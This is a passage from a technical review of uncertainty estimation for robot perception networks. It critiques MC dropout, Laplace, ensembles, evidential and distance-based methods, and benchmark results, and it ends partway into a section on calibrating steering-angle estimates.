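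Loquercio and colleagues justify the search with a lemma. It states that the rate with the lowest NLL also brings the dropout distribution over weights as close as possible to the true one, meaning the distribution that the training data imply. The lemma measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The proof has three steps:

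1. Assume that the network, averaged over the true distribution of weights, predicts the labels very well.
2. Swap in the dropout distribution. The network's function is the same in both cases, so minimising the difference between the predictions also minimises the difference between the weight distributions.
3. Assume normal outputs and nearly noise-free labels. The difference between the predictions then reduces to the NLL.

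Step 2 does not follow, because two weight distributions can give the same predictions without being close to each other. Take a network that computes $y = (w_1 + w_2)x$. Suppose one distribution fixes both weights at 0.5, and another draws $w_1$ from a wide range and sets $w_2 = 1 - w_1$. Both give $y = x$ for every input with no spread, yet the KL divergence between them is infinite. The implication holds only in the other direction, since close weight distributions must give close predictions.

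A more basic difficulty is that dropout allows each weight only two values, zero and its trained value, while Bayesian models of neural networks normally spread their probability over a continuous range. The KL divergence in the lemma is therefore infinite at every dropout rate, so no rate minimises it. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) compared dropout with exact solutions on simple problems and found that dropout gave the true model zero probability.

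The search is still a reasonable way to fit the variance to the network's errors, even without the lemma. But the lemma sums over the training data, where errors are usually smaller than on new images. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests tuning the rate on a separate calibration set, which avoids this bias. Either way, the fit holds only for images like those in the tuning data, and a city driving set would contain nothing like the mountain village.

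### Three tests on recorded images

Loquercio and colleagues compared the combined method with Monte Carlo dropout, assumed density filtering, and a network trained to output its own variance. The other three methods all needed special training. Lower values are better for the errors and the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

| Method | Steering error | Steering NLL | Motion error | Motion NLL | Object accuracy | Object NLL |
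|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | −0.72 | 5.99 | 6.96 | 93.2% | 4.79 |
| Assumed density filtering | 0.10 | −0.89 | 6.12 | 5.74 | 93.7% | 15.2 |
| Trained variance output | 0.11 | −1.1 | 6.79 | 5.28 | did not converge | none |
| Combined method | 0.09 | −1.0 | 5.91 | 4.07 | 94.0% | 2.65 |

The steering test used about 70,000 images from a car, in six recordings, one of which was kept for testing. The trained variance output had a slightly better NLL than the combined method but made larger steering errors. The combined method, which doesn't require retraining, matched the accuracy of Monte Carlo dropout.

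In the motion test, a network had to predict how the pixels of a moving object would shift in the next, unseen video frame. The paper's headline figure, described in the abstract as a gain of up to 23% "in accuracy", is the fall in NLL on this test from 5.28 to 4.07. The motion error was only about 1% lower than with Monte Carlo dropout. A percentage change in NLL is hard to interpret because measuring motion in different units adds the same constant to every score, which changes the percentage. The difference of 1.21 is more informative, and means that the combined method typically gave the correct answer more than three times the probability density that the trained variance output gave it. The answers treated as correct came from another neural network, which had access to the next frame, so any mistakes it made affect the scores.

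For object recognition, the networks sorted small images into ten classes. The combined method ranks best, but every NLL in the table is worse than 2.3, the ordinary NLL from giving each class a probability of 10%. The paper may compute NLL differently, so its scores should not be compared with those from elsewhere.

In an appendix, Loquercio and colleagues tested what happens when engineers get the sensor noise wrong. They added noise to the steering images but kept the variance assumed in the combined method at 0.01. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

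| Method | True noise 0.01 | True noise 0.05 | True noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Assumed density filtering | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Trained variance output | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Combined method | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

They conclude that their method copes better than the others with growing noise. That is true at a noise level of 0.1, but at 0.05 the combined method tied for last. Its score also fell by more than 0.8 from the lowest noise level to the highest, so a camera that degrades in service would make the estimates much worse unless someone updated the assumed noise.

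### The simulated quadrotor

In the fourth experiment, Loquercio and colleagues put a network inside a control loop. A conventional flight model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) leaves out effects such as air drag, so the team trained a small network to predict six corrections to the model's accelerations from the drone's current state. Whenever the network's uncertainty exceeded five times its average on held-out data, the controller used the conventional model without the corrections. The table gives the tracking error on two simulated paths, flown at up to 7 m/s.

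| Controller | Circle | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 0.271 | 0.299 |
| With a linear correction | 0.086 | 0.298 |
| With the network's correction | 0.086 | 0.255 |
| With the network's correction, ignored when uncertain | 0.084 | 0.234 |

On the figure of eight, the network's correction cut the error from 0.299 to 0.255, about two thirds of the total gain, and the uncertainty threshold cut it by a further 8%, to 0.234. On the circle, the threshold made a difference of only 2%, and a simple linear correction did as well as the network.

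Loquercio and colleagues offer this experiment as a demonstration of full integration, so it bears directly on their "only if" claim. Even without an uncertainty estimate, the network flew both paths at least as accurately as the conventional alternatives, so in this task the estimate improved a controller that already worked. A task in which the plain network sometimes lost control of the drone would have been a stronger test of that claim.

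The paper also describes the two test paths as unseen in training, but its appendix says the training data included circles and figures of eight with the same 4 m radius, at speeds from 1 to 8 m/s. At most, the exact combination of path and speed was new. The paper gives one error per path, without the variation over repeated flights, so it is hard to judge whether a 2% difference is more than chance. It also doesn't compare the threshold with a simpler safeguard, such as a cap on the size of the corrections, or test the rival uncertainty estimates in the same controller.

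Loquercio and colleagues measured the quality of the variances and, in one simulation, how closely a drone followed its path. They did not fly a real drone or drive a car in these experiments, and they did not count crashes, near misses or false alarms.

### Osband's objection to dropout

In a 2016 workshop paper, Ian Osband argued that dropout does not measure model uncertainty. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) summarises the argument as dropout estimating risk instead. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a thousand times still faces a risk on the next toss, but has little uncertainty about whether the coin is fair. Model uncertainty should likewise shrink as data accumulate, but the spread of dropout's predictions need not shrink if the dropout rate is fixed.

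Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this. Copying every training example a thousand times, while keeping the dropout rate and the rest of the training objective fixed, changes neither the best weights nor the spread. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but it isolates the problem.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's calculation for a single layer of $K$ weights. With dropout rate $p$ and training labels that average $\bar{y}$, the spread after training is

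$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{K p (1-p)\,\bar{y}^2}{(K - Kp + p)^2}$$

The formula contains neither the number of training examples nor the scatter of their labels. With 500 weights, a rate of 0.2 and an average label of 10, it gives 0.05. If the engineer raises the rate to 0.5, the "uncertainty" quadruples to 0.2, even though the data haven't changed.

The variance also grows with the square of the output. By this formula, a steering angle of 20 degrees would have 100 times the variance of an angle of 2 degrees, however familiar the scene. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same tendency in small multilayer networks, although extra layers after the last dropout layer can weaken it. This tendency may also explain the low uncertainty that Loquercio and colleagues found on well-lit frames of straight driving, where the steering angles were close to zero.

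Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) respond to the objection about data in *Concrete Dropout*. They agree that a fixed dropout rate cannot give good uncertainty estimates, so they learn the rate during training. Their training objective pushes the rate towards 0.5 when data are scarce and towards zero as data accumulate. On an artificial problem, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the model uncertainty fell too. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but point out that there is no guarantee of how close the result is to the exact Bayesian answer.

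Loquercio and colleagues' search for a dropout rate is a similar partial answer, since it fits the overall size of the spread to observed errors. It doesn't show whether the spread is larger where it should be. The mountain village needs a high variance and the city street needs a low one, but a single dropout rate scales both together.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout networks become less certain where they have no training data. They trained small networks on points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap, while the spread of the dropout predictions stayed almost flat. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in the empty region, but its variance was the same there as everywhere else. Combining several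 networks with different random starting weights restored much of the expected pattern, but this requires training additional networks. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method outright. These were toy problems, but the failures give little reason to expect the method to detect when a robot is in an unfamiliar environment.

Larger studies reached similar conclusions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that dropout estimates changed with the dropout rate, the length of training and the size of the network, and consistently had difficulty detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that untuned dropout might still be good enough when only the ranking of inputs matters. The quadrotor's threshold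 needed only the ranking, because it compared each estimate with the average of the others. But a planner that converts the variance into a safety margin in metres needs the size of the variance to be accurate.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from the same trained weights but uses the training data to estimate how firmly they determine each weight. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992, and appliedAI's training slides, *robustly representing uncertainty through sampling*, list it among the best-known approximate methods. The slides describe the ideal that all these methods approximate as retraining the network hundreds of times and comparing the results.

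Training searches for the weights $w^*$ with the lowest loss. Near that point the loss is roughly a bowl, and its curvature in each direction forms a matrix $H$. If moving a weight slightly makes the fit to the data much worse, the bowl is steep and the data leave little doubt about that weight. A flat direction means that many values fit equally well. The approximation treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around $w^*$ with covariance $H^{-1}$. For an input $x$, let $g(x)$ be the vector that records how much the output changes with each weight. The model variance is then

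$$\mathrm{Var}_{model}(x) \approx g(x)^{\top} H^{-1} g(x)$$

In a toy model with two weights, one responds to lane markings and the other to stone walls. Each weight has a variance of 1 before training, and each label has a noise variance of 1. The training set contains 99 images with lane markings and none with stone walls, so the curvature is $99 + 1 = 100$ for the first weight and 1 for the second. The model variance is therefore 0.01 for a city image with lane markings and 1 for a village image with stone walls. Copying the training set once and treating the copies as new observations would halve the city variance to about 0.005 and leave the village variance at 1. Osband found that dropout lacks this dependence on the amount of data.

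The first difficulty is the size of the curvature matrix. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries and takes up about 4 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Engineers therefore simplify it, for instance by ignoring the interactions between weights or by treating only the last layer as uncertain. A last-layer version depends on the features computed by the earlier layers. If those layers produce the same features for a stone wall in the village as for an office block, the variance will be low even though the village is unfamiliar.

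The village's variance of 1 in the toy model also came entirely from the assumption made before training. If the engineers had assumed 4, the variance would have been 4, regardless of how much city driving the training data included. So the Laplace approximation can show that the network is more uncertain in the village than in the city, but someone still has to choose the scale of that uncertainty. Computing the curvature also requires the training data, or at least a good sample of it, which a supplier who delivers only the finished network may not provide.

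### Avoiding the repeated passes

Other methods are designed to reduce the computing time. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, describes formulas that pass the randomness of dropout through the layers as means and variances, much as assumed density filtering does with sensor noise. These formulas replace the repeated passes with one but require further approximations. They still calculate the spread caused by dropout, so Osband's objection applies to them too.

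*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) runs the network twice on each image. The network also takes a second input, which is blank on the first pass and contains the network's first answer on the second. The distance between the two answers is the uncertainty estimate. During training, the second input is either blank or the correct answer, so a wrong first answer creates a combination of inputs that did not occur in training, and the second answer is likely to differ from the first. On two standard image collections, the correlation between this distance and the true error was above 0.9. Durasov and colleagues report results on a par with those of ensembles (groups of separately trained networks), with much less computation.

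ZigZag fails if the network ignores the second input or copies it whenever it is not blank, because the uncertainty estimate is then zero for every image. The training objective does not rule out either shortcut, though the experiments suggest that neither occurred. The distance is also not a variance, so it would have to be converted before a planner could use it. And because ZigZag changes the network's first layer and trains the network with the extra input, a team with a finished network would have to retrain it.

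## Training networks that report their own uncertainty

A team that trains its own network can build in an uncertainty estimate. It can add an output for the variance, train several networks, put probability distributions on the weights, or measure how far each image lies from the training set. These methods differ widely in computing time. An extra output adds almost nothing, whereas an ensemble of five networks multiplies the time by five.

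### A variance output

The cheapest option is a network with two outputs for each image $x$, a steering angle $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. No training image comes with a correct variance, so the loss function has to teach it indirectly. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal popularised this approach for computer vision in 2017 with the loss

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x)$$

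where $y$ is the recorded angle. A larger variance shrinks the first term and raises the second. If the network errs by 1 degree on half of its dusk images and by 3 degrees on the other half, and cannot tell the halves apart, the loss is lowest at a variance of 5, the mean squared error.

The predicted variance captures data uncertainty, including ambiguity unrelated to pixel noise. Suppose that at a fork in the road, half the recorded drivers steered 20 degrees left and half steered 20 degrees right. The network learns a mean of 0 and a variance of 400. The variance is a useful warning, but steering at the mean would send the car toward the divider, because a single normal distribution cannot represent two separate answers.

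During training, each image's effect on the predicted angle is proportional to $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so the same error has one hundredth of the effect at a variance of 100 that it has at a variance of 1. Training may therefore raise the variance on hard images and leave the errors large, which might explain why this method steered worst in Loquercio and colleagues' comparison. The loss also doesn't determine the variance in the mountain village, where the network has to extrapolate and may well predict the small variance of an ordinary city street.

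### Deep ensembles

In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed training several such networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The prediction is the average of their angles. The total variance follows the same formula as in Loquercio and colleagues' method, with networks in place of dropout passes: the average of the networks' own variances estimates data uncertainty, and the variance between their angles estimates model uncertainty. Many different functions fit the city images about equally well, and different starting weights lead training to different ones. Training on the city images makes these functions agree in the city, but they can still disagree in the village.

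The ensemble members may not disagree there either, because they share an architecture and training images. All of them may treat a stone wall as an office block. Five members also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their answers follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated model variance is about 70% of the true variance, and reducing this to 20% would take 51 networks. Such an estimate may be good enough for an alarm threshold, but it is a poor basis for a safety margin in metres.

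Training, memory and running time all grow in proportion to $M$, though the members can run in parallel. Some designs save memory by having the members share most of their layers and differ only in the last few, but this removes much of the variety that the method depends on.

### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Engineers choose a prior $p(W)$ before training, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data $D$ into a posterior $p(W \mid D)$. The prediction averages over all weights:

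$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\,p(W \mid D)\,dW$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. The usual approximation, variational inference, gives each weight its own mean and variance and adjusts them to minimise

$$-\mathrm{E}_{q(W)}\big[\log p(D \mid W)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second keeps the approximate posterior $q$ close to the prior. Storing $q$ takes twice as many values as storing a single set of weights. In operation, the computer draws random weights from $q$ and runs the network once for each draw, so the running time is similar to that of Monte Carlo dropout.

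In principle the result covers both kinds of uncertainty, but the approximation usually treats the weights as independent, even though they are not. The prior is also hard to choose, because engineers have no real beliefs about how large any individual weight should be.

Lee tackles these problems for robots by learning the prior instead of setting it by hand, and by using a sparse representation to make richer posteriors practical to compute. Lee also treats the trained network as a sparse Gaussian process, which can return a variance without the repeated passes that sampling needs. The tests cover object detection and inverse dynamics (working out the forces that produce a desired movement). In a later chapter, Lee uses Gaussian processes to estimate the uncertainty of a network that aligns 3D scans with a digital model, for a flying robot arm partly controlled by a human operator.

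### Evidential networks

An evidential network is a single network that outputs a distribution over possible predictions. For $K$ classes it returns non-negative numbers $e_1, \dots, e_K$, called evidence. In the standard version, which Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, place in a Bayesian framework, these set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one:

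$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $u$ is the uncertainty. If the classes are car, truck and bicycle, evidence of 27, 0 and 0 gives "car" a probability of 93%, with $u = 0.1$. Evidence of 9, 9 and 9 gives each class a probability of one third, also with $u = 0.1$, as for a blurred but familiar picture. With no evidence at all, each class still gets one third, but $u = 1$. An ordinary softmax assigns each class one third in both of the last two cases.

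*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extends the idea to continuous outputs such as steering angles. The network returns four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the data variance is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$. Dividing the data variance by $\nu$, which acts like a count of relevant examples, gives the model variance. The network produces both variances in one pass, which would suit a robot very well if they measured the kinds of uncertainty they are named for.

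### The case against evidential networks

Training data contain outcomes, such as heads or tails, but not the degree of belief that a learner ought to have after a certain number of tosses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a loss function therefore has nothing to compare the learner's stated uncertainty with. Many evidential losses average an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution, so spreading out that distribution only raises the loss. For a coin toss, a firm prediction of 50% heads has a logarithmic loss of 0.693 whichever side comes up, but an even mixture of 40% and 60% has an average loss of 0.714. The loss is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point at the observed frequency, whether the learner has seen two tosses or two thousand.

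In practice, designers add a penalty with weight $\lambda$ that pulls the distribution back towards "no evidence". Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what happens then. For a wide class of these losses, training pushes the network towards

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,p(k \mid x)$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$. The number of training examples does not appear. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the sum $S$ is 110 and $u$ is 0.09, whether the team has a thousand images or a million. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $u$ is 0.5. The "model uncertainty" on familiar images is thus a setting that the engineer chose. Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on growing amounts of data and found that accuracy rose while the stated model uncertainty stayed almost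 constant. They point out an error in Bengs and colleagues' proofs, which give a point distribution an entropy of zero instead of minus infinity, but their own analysis supports the same criticism.

Other work reports practical problems with evidential networks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) attributes the apparent success of deep evidential regression to the way its uncertainties converge during training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) trained an evidential network on four images of handwritten digits. Two of the images ended up in a region of zero evidence, where the standard losses give no training signal, and accuracy stopped rising.

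Defenders have mostly responded by making weaker claims for the method. Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data, and reinterpret it as "distributional" uncertainty, which concerns the class probabilities for one input and excludes uncertainty about the weights. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) also accepts the theoretical criticism and uses the method as a heuristic, with a penalty and early stopping to prevent the collapse to a point. This is defensible for some purposes, such as an alarm, which only requires $u$ to be higher in the village than in the city. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, likewise describe evidential uncertainty as relative, not absolute. But a team that keeps collecting data until $u$ falls below a target might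 never finish.

To improve evidential networks, Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This *distillation* detected unfamiliar images and errors better than standard evidential methods. Training several networks takes more computation, but the final network still estimates its uncertainty in a single pass. However, it learns the spread only on training images, where the other networks mostly agree, and has to extrapolate to other images.

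### Distance from the training data

Distance-based methods look at the features that the network computes just before its output. After training, engineers record the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features over the training set, often separately for each class. For a new image with features $f(x)$, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-m)}$$

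The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations the image lies from the centre, allowing for correlations between features. With 512 features, one covariance matrix takes about 1 megabyte, and the calculation adds little computation to a single forward pass.

The method fails when the network gives an unfamiliar scene familiar features. Designers try to prevent this with limits on how far training can stretch or squeeze distances between images:

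$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) regularises the network in a similar way, then measures how dense the training features are around the new image. A related method, SNGP, puts a Gaussian process on top of the features to turn distance into a variance. With a single noise-free training image, a prior variance of 1 and the common kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is now the plain distance between the features, the model variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. This is 0 at the training image, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and nearly 1 at a distance of 3.

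A raw distance measures only how unfamiliar an input is. It is not in degrees or metres, and it can be small for a dusk image full of glare if the training set had many such images. The limits above also apply to distances between pixel values, and two pictures of the same street can differ in more pixels than a picture of a wall and a picture of a doorway.

### How the methods compare in 2026

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the same tests, using two image collections, ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes). The refusal score in the table is the accuracy on the images left after the classifier refuses the most uncertain ones, averaged over all the shares it might refuse. The other columns give the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Unfamiliar images are "near"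 if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they do not.

| Method | ImageNet refusal | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Ensemble read as a credal set | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
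| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |

Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for good results on all tasks, and DDU where efficiency matters. The gains over a plain network are modest. On ImageNet, the ensemble barely improves the detection of near images, and DDU makes it clearly worse. The ensemble members' separate predictions can also be used to build a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions. This detects unfamiliar images better than averaging the predictions does, with little extra computation. Sharing layers between members can severely harm detection, and one such ensemble scored 0.50 on near images for CIFAR-10.

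These results come from classifying photographs, and the ranking of methods may not hold for networks that output steering angles or flight corrections. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran 13 tasks on the same two collections, and on nine of them the ranking differed substantially between the collections. Their main ImageNet test used slightly corrupted pictures as the unfamiliar ones, and DDU came last. The Mahalanobis method came first, but it was the only one they had trained to detect exactly that level of corruption, and its lead disappeared at the next level.

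### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

For classifiers, researchers usually measure total uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. They use the average entropy of the individual predictions to estimate data uncertainty. To estimate model uncertainty, they use the difference between these two entropies, called mutual information, which measures how much the predictions disagree. Mucsányi and colleagues computed both estimates for 12 methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. The split therefore failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since images with high data uncertainty would often have low model uncertainty if it worked.

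Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues put this part at no more than 0.45 for a related way of splitting, so the formulas seem to cause much of the rest. They got better results by pairing the entropy of a plain network with the Mahalanobis distance. The two had a correlation of only 0.15, and the distance was unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed about an image. A random number would also have a low correlation with entropy, but the distance did detect unfamiliar images. These results suggest that two separate estimators can work where splitting one estimate fails.

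There is a theoretical obstacle to a clean split as well. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) concludes that an exact one is impossible and points to prediction intervals in simple linear models. The simplest case is estimating an average from $n$ noisy measurements with variance $\sigma^2$. The next measurement then has a predictive variance of

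$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $n = 4$, the noise term $\sigma^2$ is 4 and the "model" term $\sigma^2/n$ is 1. If the noise variance rises to 16, the terms become 16 and 4, so noise raises the "model" term even though the learner has as many examples as before. The variances still add up, but the interval widths do not, since the total standard deviation in the first case is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, not $2 + 1 = 3$.

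The boundary also depends on the available information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to an observer but largely predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce data uncertainty. A radar provides such features for the car at dusk.

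*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from the decision. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

$$h = \min_a \mathrm{E}\big[\ell(a,z)\big]$$

where $\ell(a,z)$ is the loss from action $a$ if the true state is $z$. With squared error as the loss, $h$ is the variance. For a robot whose failure costs 1,000 and whose stop costs 1, a failure probability of 0.0005 gives $h = 0.5$, while any probability above 0.001 gives $h = 1$, because the robot stops. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would be expected to lower $h$. This definition is coherent and tied to what the robot does, but it requires engineers to predict how training on data they do not have would change the network.

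Separating model uncertainty from data uncertainty is still useful if engineers check the split by experiment. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) collects more data wherever uncertainty is high and retrains the models. It counts the uncertainty that disappears after retraining as model uncertainty and the rest as data uncertainty. A team could do this with recordings from the village, but not while the car is driving through it.

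A robot should therefore not use such a split to choose between two safety responses. Suppose a car switches to radar when the data term is high and slows down when the model term is high. With a correlation of 0.8 or more, both terms would usually be high together, and small errors would determine which response the car chose. It is safer to use the total to trigger a response that suits both cases, such as slowing down. A separate distance score can mark unfamiliar scenes for later study.

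Even choosing new training data, the classic use of model uncertainty, does not clearly require separating model uncertainty from total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues let networks select their own training examples. On one set of tabular data, an ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy when it selected by model uncertainty and 85.7% when it selected by total uncertainty. A plain network with random selection reached 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, selecting by total and by model uncertainty worked equally well. However, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026) found that mutual information was the best of the measures they tested for detecting unfamiliar inputs. So a quantity can be useful for one task without being a pure measure of model uncertainty.

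### Choosing for a small drone and for a car

The table gives costs relative to one plain network, for an ensemble of five.

| Method | What it captures | Training | Memory | Running time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | Data uncertainty | 1× | 1× | 1 pass | Low variance in unfamiliar scenes |
| Deep ensemble | Both, not cleanly separated | 5× | 5× | 5 passes, or 1 in parallel | All members make the same mistake |
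| Bayesian neural network | Both, in principle | Over 1× | 2× | 1 pass per sample | Poor approximation, arbitrary prior |
| Evidential network | Relative doubt | 1× | 1× | 1 pass | Size depends on the penalty weight |
| Distance score | Unfamiliarity | 1× | Slightly over 1× | 1 pass | Unfamiliar scene with familiar features |
| Distilled ensemble | Approximates the ensemble | 6× | 1× | 1 pass | Spread not learned outside the training images |

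If a drone flies at 7 m/s and its computer needs 25 ms for one pass of its camera network, an ensemble of five would take 125 ms, in which the drone covers almost 0.9 m. A variance output combined with a distance score needs little more than 25 ms and covers both glare and unfamiliar places. That is the better first choice here, provided that the team tests it on scenes that differ only slightly from the training data, where DDU was weak. If it fails there, distillation is an alternative that moves most of the computation to the training computers. Whether an ensemble is practical depends more on the size of the network than on the size of the drone. A small network that corrects a flight model, like the one in Loquercio and colleagues' quadrotor, may need so little computation that the drone can easily run five copies.

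A car with several processors can run five networks in parallel. If each has 25 million weights, they need about 500 megabytes in total at 32-bit precision. For such a car, the best-supported choice is an ensemble whose members each output a variance, and a distance score on one member adds almost no computation. But five networks that process the same camera image can all miss the same pedestrian. If the car doesn't yet have an independent radar or lidar detector, it would be better to use the computing power for that first.

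## Calibrating the estimates and bounding their errors

An ensemble can assign more uncertainty to dusk images than to midday ones and still report a spread of 1 degree where the typical error is 3, which would make a planner's safety margins too small. After training, engineers can correct the size of the estimates using labelled recordings that the network was not trained on. *Recalibration* adjusts the stated probabilities until they match observed frequencies. *Conformal prediction* uses the network's past errors to compute a bound on the next one, with a guaranteed average failure rate.

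### Why raw confidence is usually wrong

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that this was no longer true in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, an older five-layer design had an average gap of 4.9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A more accurate network with 110 layers was overconfident, with a gap of 16.5 points.

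One explanation for overconfidence is that training minimises the negative log-likelihood. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower this loss further by becoming more confident, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. In one training run, the loss on test images rose in the later stages while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A team that picks the most accurate version of a network may therefore pick an overconfident one.

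Newer networks can be underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent image classifiers tested on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 9.4 percentage points. Engineers therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each network.

### Temperature scaling

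Temperature scaling corrects a classifier with a single number $T$, the temperature, which divides every raw score before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The procedure is short:

1. Set aside labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Run the finished network on them and store the raw scores.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on these images.
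4. Divide all future scores by that $T$.

With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for car, truck and bicycle, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "car" from 67% to 51%, while a temperature below 1 would raise it. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change. For Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 points to 1.3. A correction with thousands of parameters overfitted the calibration images and widened the gap to 25.5 points.

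Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the search in step 3 is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. They also point out that the search goes wrong if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration images, because the loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and the scaled network becomes completely certain of every prediction. This could easily happen to a robotics team with a good network and few labels. A classifier that is right 99.5% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 200 independent images. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1 so that scaling can never raise the confidence, but this would also prevent it from correcting an underconfident network like ConvNeXt.

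A temperature that suits familiar images may not suit others. Hekler and colleagues corrupted test images with noise, blur and similar effects at five levels of severity. For EVA, another recent network, temperature scaling made the average gap 1.8 points larger than no correction did at level 4, and 3.4 points larger at level 5. This is probably because corruption lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. An underconfident network's accuracy can fall somewhat before the network becomes overconfident, but scaling on clean images removes that margin. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models (2025)*, which studies large networks that turn images and written instructions into robot movements, also describes calibration under shift as unsolved.

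### Recalibrating steering angles

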